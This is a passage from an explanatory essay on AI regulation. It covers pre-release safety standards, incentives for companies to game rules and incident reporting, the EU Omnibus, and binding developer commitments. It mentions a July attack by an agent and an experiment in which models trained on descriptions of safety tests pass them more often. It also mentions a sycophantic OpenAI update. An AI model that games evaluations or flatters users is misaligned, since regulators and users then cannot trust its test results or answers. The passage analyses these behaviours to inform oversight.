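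In OpenAI's tests after the July attack, attacks became far rarer when the model ran with the instructions and software from its products, which suggests that defences outside the model help. But the model matters too. Shen and colleagues found that a newer model nearly closed the ethics gap in their consultancies. Defences outside the model also cost money, and the people who have to pay for them are often not the ones who profit from the model. Großmann adds that institutions change as they adapt. Public bodies have long relied on the time it takes to write hundreds of objections or applications, and AI removes that protection.

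Proponents of strict limits would require developers to show that a system is safe before they build or release it. Großmann quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop AI development until someone solves the alignment problem. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* argues for restrictions that apply before development, as they do for nuclear power. It points out that companies use the most capable models internally for months before releasing them, so a test at release comes too late.

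The July attack makes that last point hard to dismiss, because the model behind most of it was never meant for release. The difficulty is deciding what counts as showing that a system is safe. No general-purpose system could meet a standard of proof, so requiring proof would amount to a ban. If the standard is strong evidence, as it is for medicines, somebody has to decide how much is enough, and some of the evidence about a feedback loop comes only from use. People who think a single failure could be fatal may accept a ban for that reason, but everyone else needs a standard that only careful developers could meet.

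### Rules also change what they measure

Regulators face a version of the developers' problem, because companies react to rules as users react to a chatbot. Under the Omnibus, for example, a company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new duties begin can keep selling the same type without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. This spares companies from recalling products, but it also gives them a reason to release a system before the deadline and then avoid redesigning it, even if the redesign would break a feedback loop.

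Counting incidents can mislead in the same way. If one company has 50 incidents and finds 40, while another has 200 and finds 20, a regulator that compares their reports will conclude that the more careful company is twice as dangerous. If the regulator then punishes companies according to how many incidents they report, both have a reason to look less closely. To counter this, the regulator could penalise an incident much more heavily if outsiders discover it first, or have inspectors plant test incidents and measure how many each company catches.

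Models can adapt to rules as well. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and others, in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests refused harmful requests more often on such tests. A regulator that publishes its methods in detail may therefore help the next generation of models pass, even if no company intends to cheat. Secret tests would avoid this, but companies and the public would find it harder to check that the tests are fair.

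Regulators must also forecast how a system will affect the world, often with less information than the developer. A trial release can mislead them because a system's effects can change as more people use it. In Cornacchia and colleagues' simulations, for example, the benefit of a navigation app can shrink or even reverse as more drivers use it. A regulator could therefore approve a harmful app based on accurate data from a successful trial with 10% of drivers.

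Lawmakers have to look even further ahead. The European Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and the presidents of the Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026. That evening, one of OpenAI's agents left the message that started the new board. No legislature can write new laws fast enough to respond to each event of that kind, so it matters a great deal whether officials can revise their requirements as they learn more.

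The AI Office now has a limited power to hold developers to their promises. If a company under investigation promises to change something, the Office can make the promise binding, publish it, and reopen the case if the facts change materially. After its sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, but no regulator had made that promise binding.
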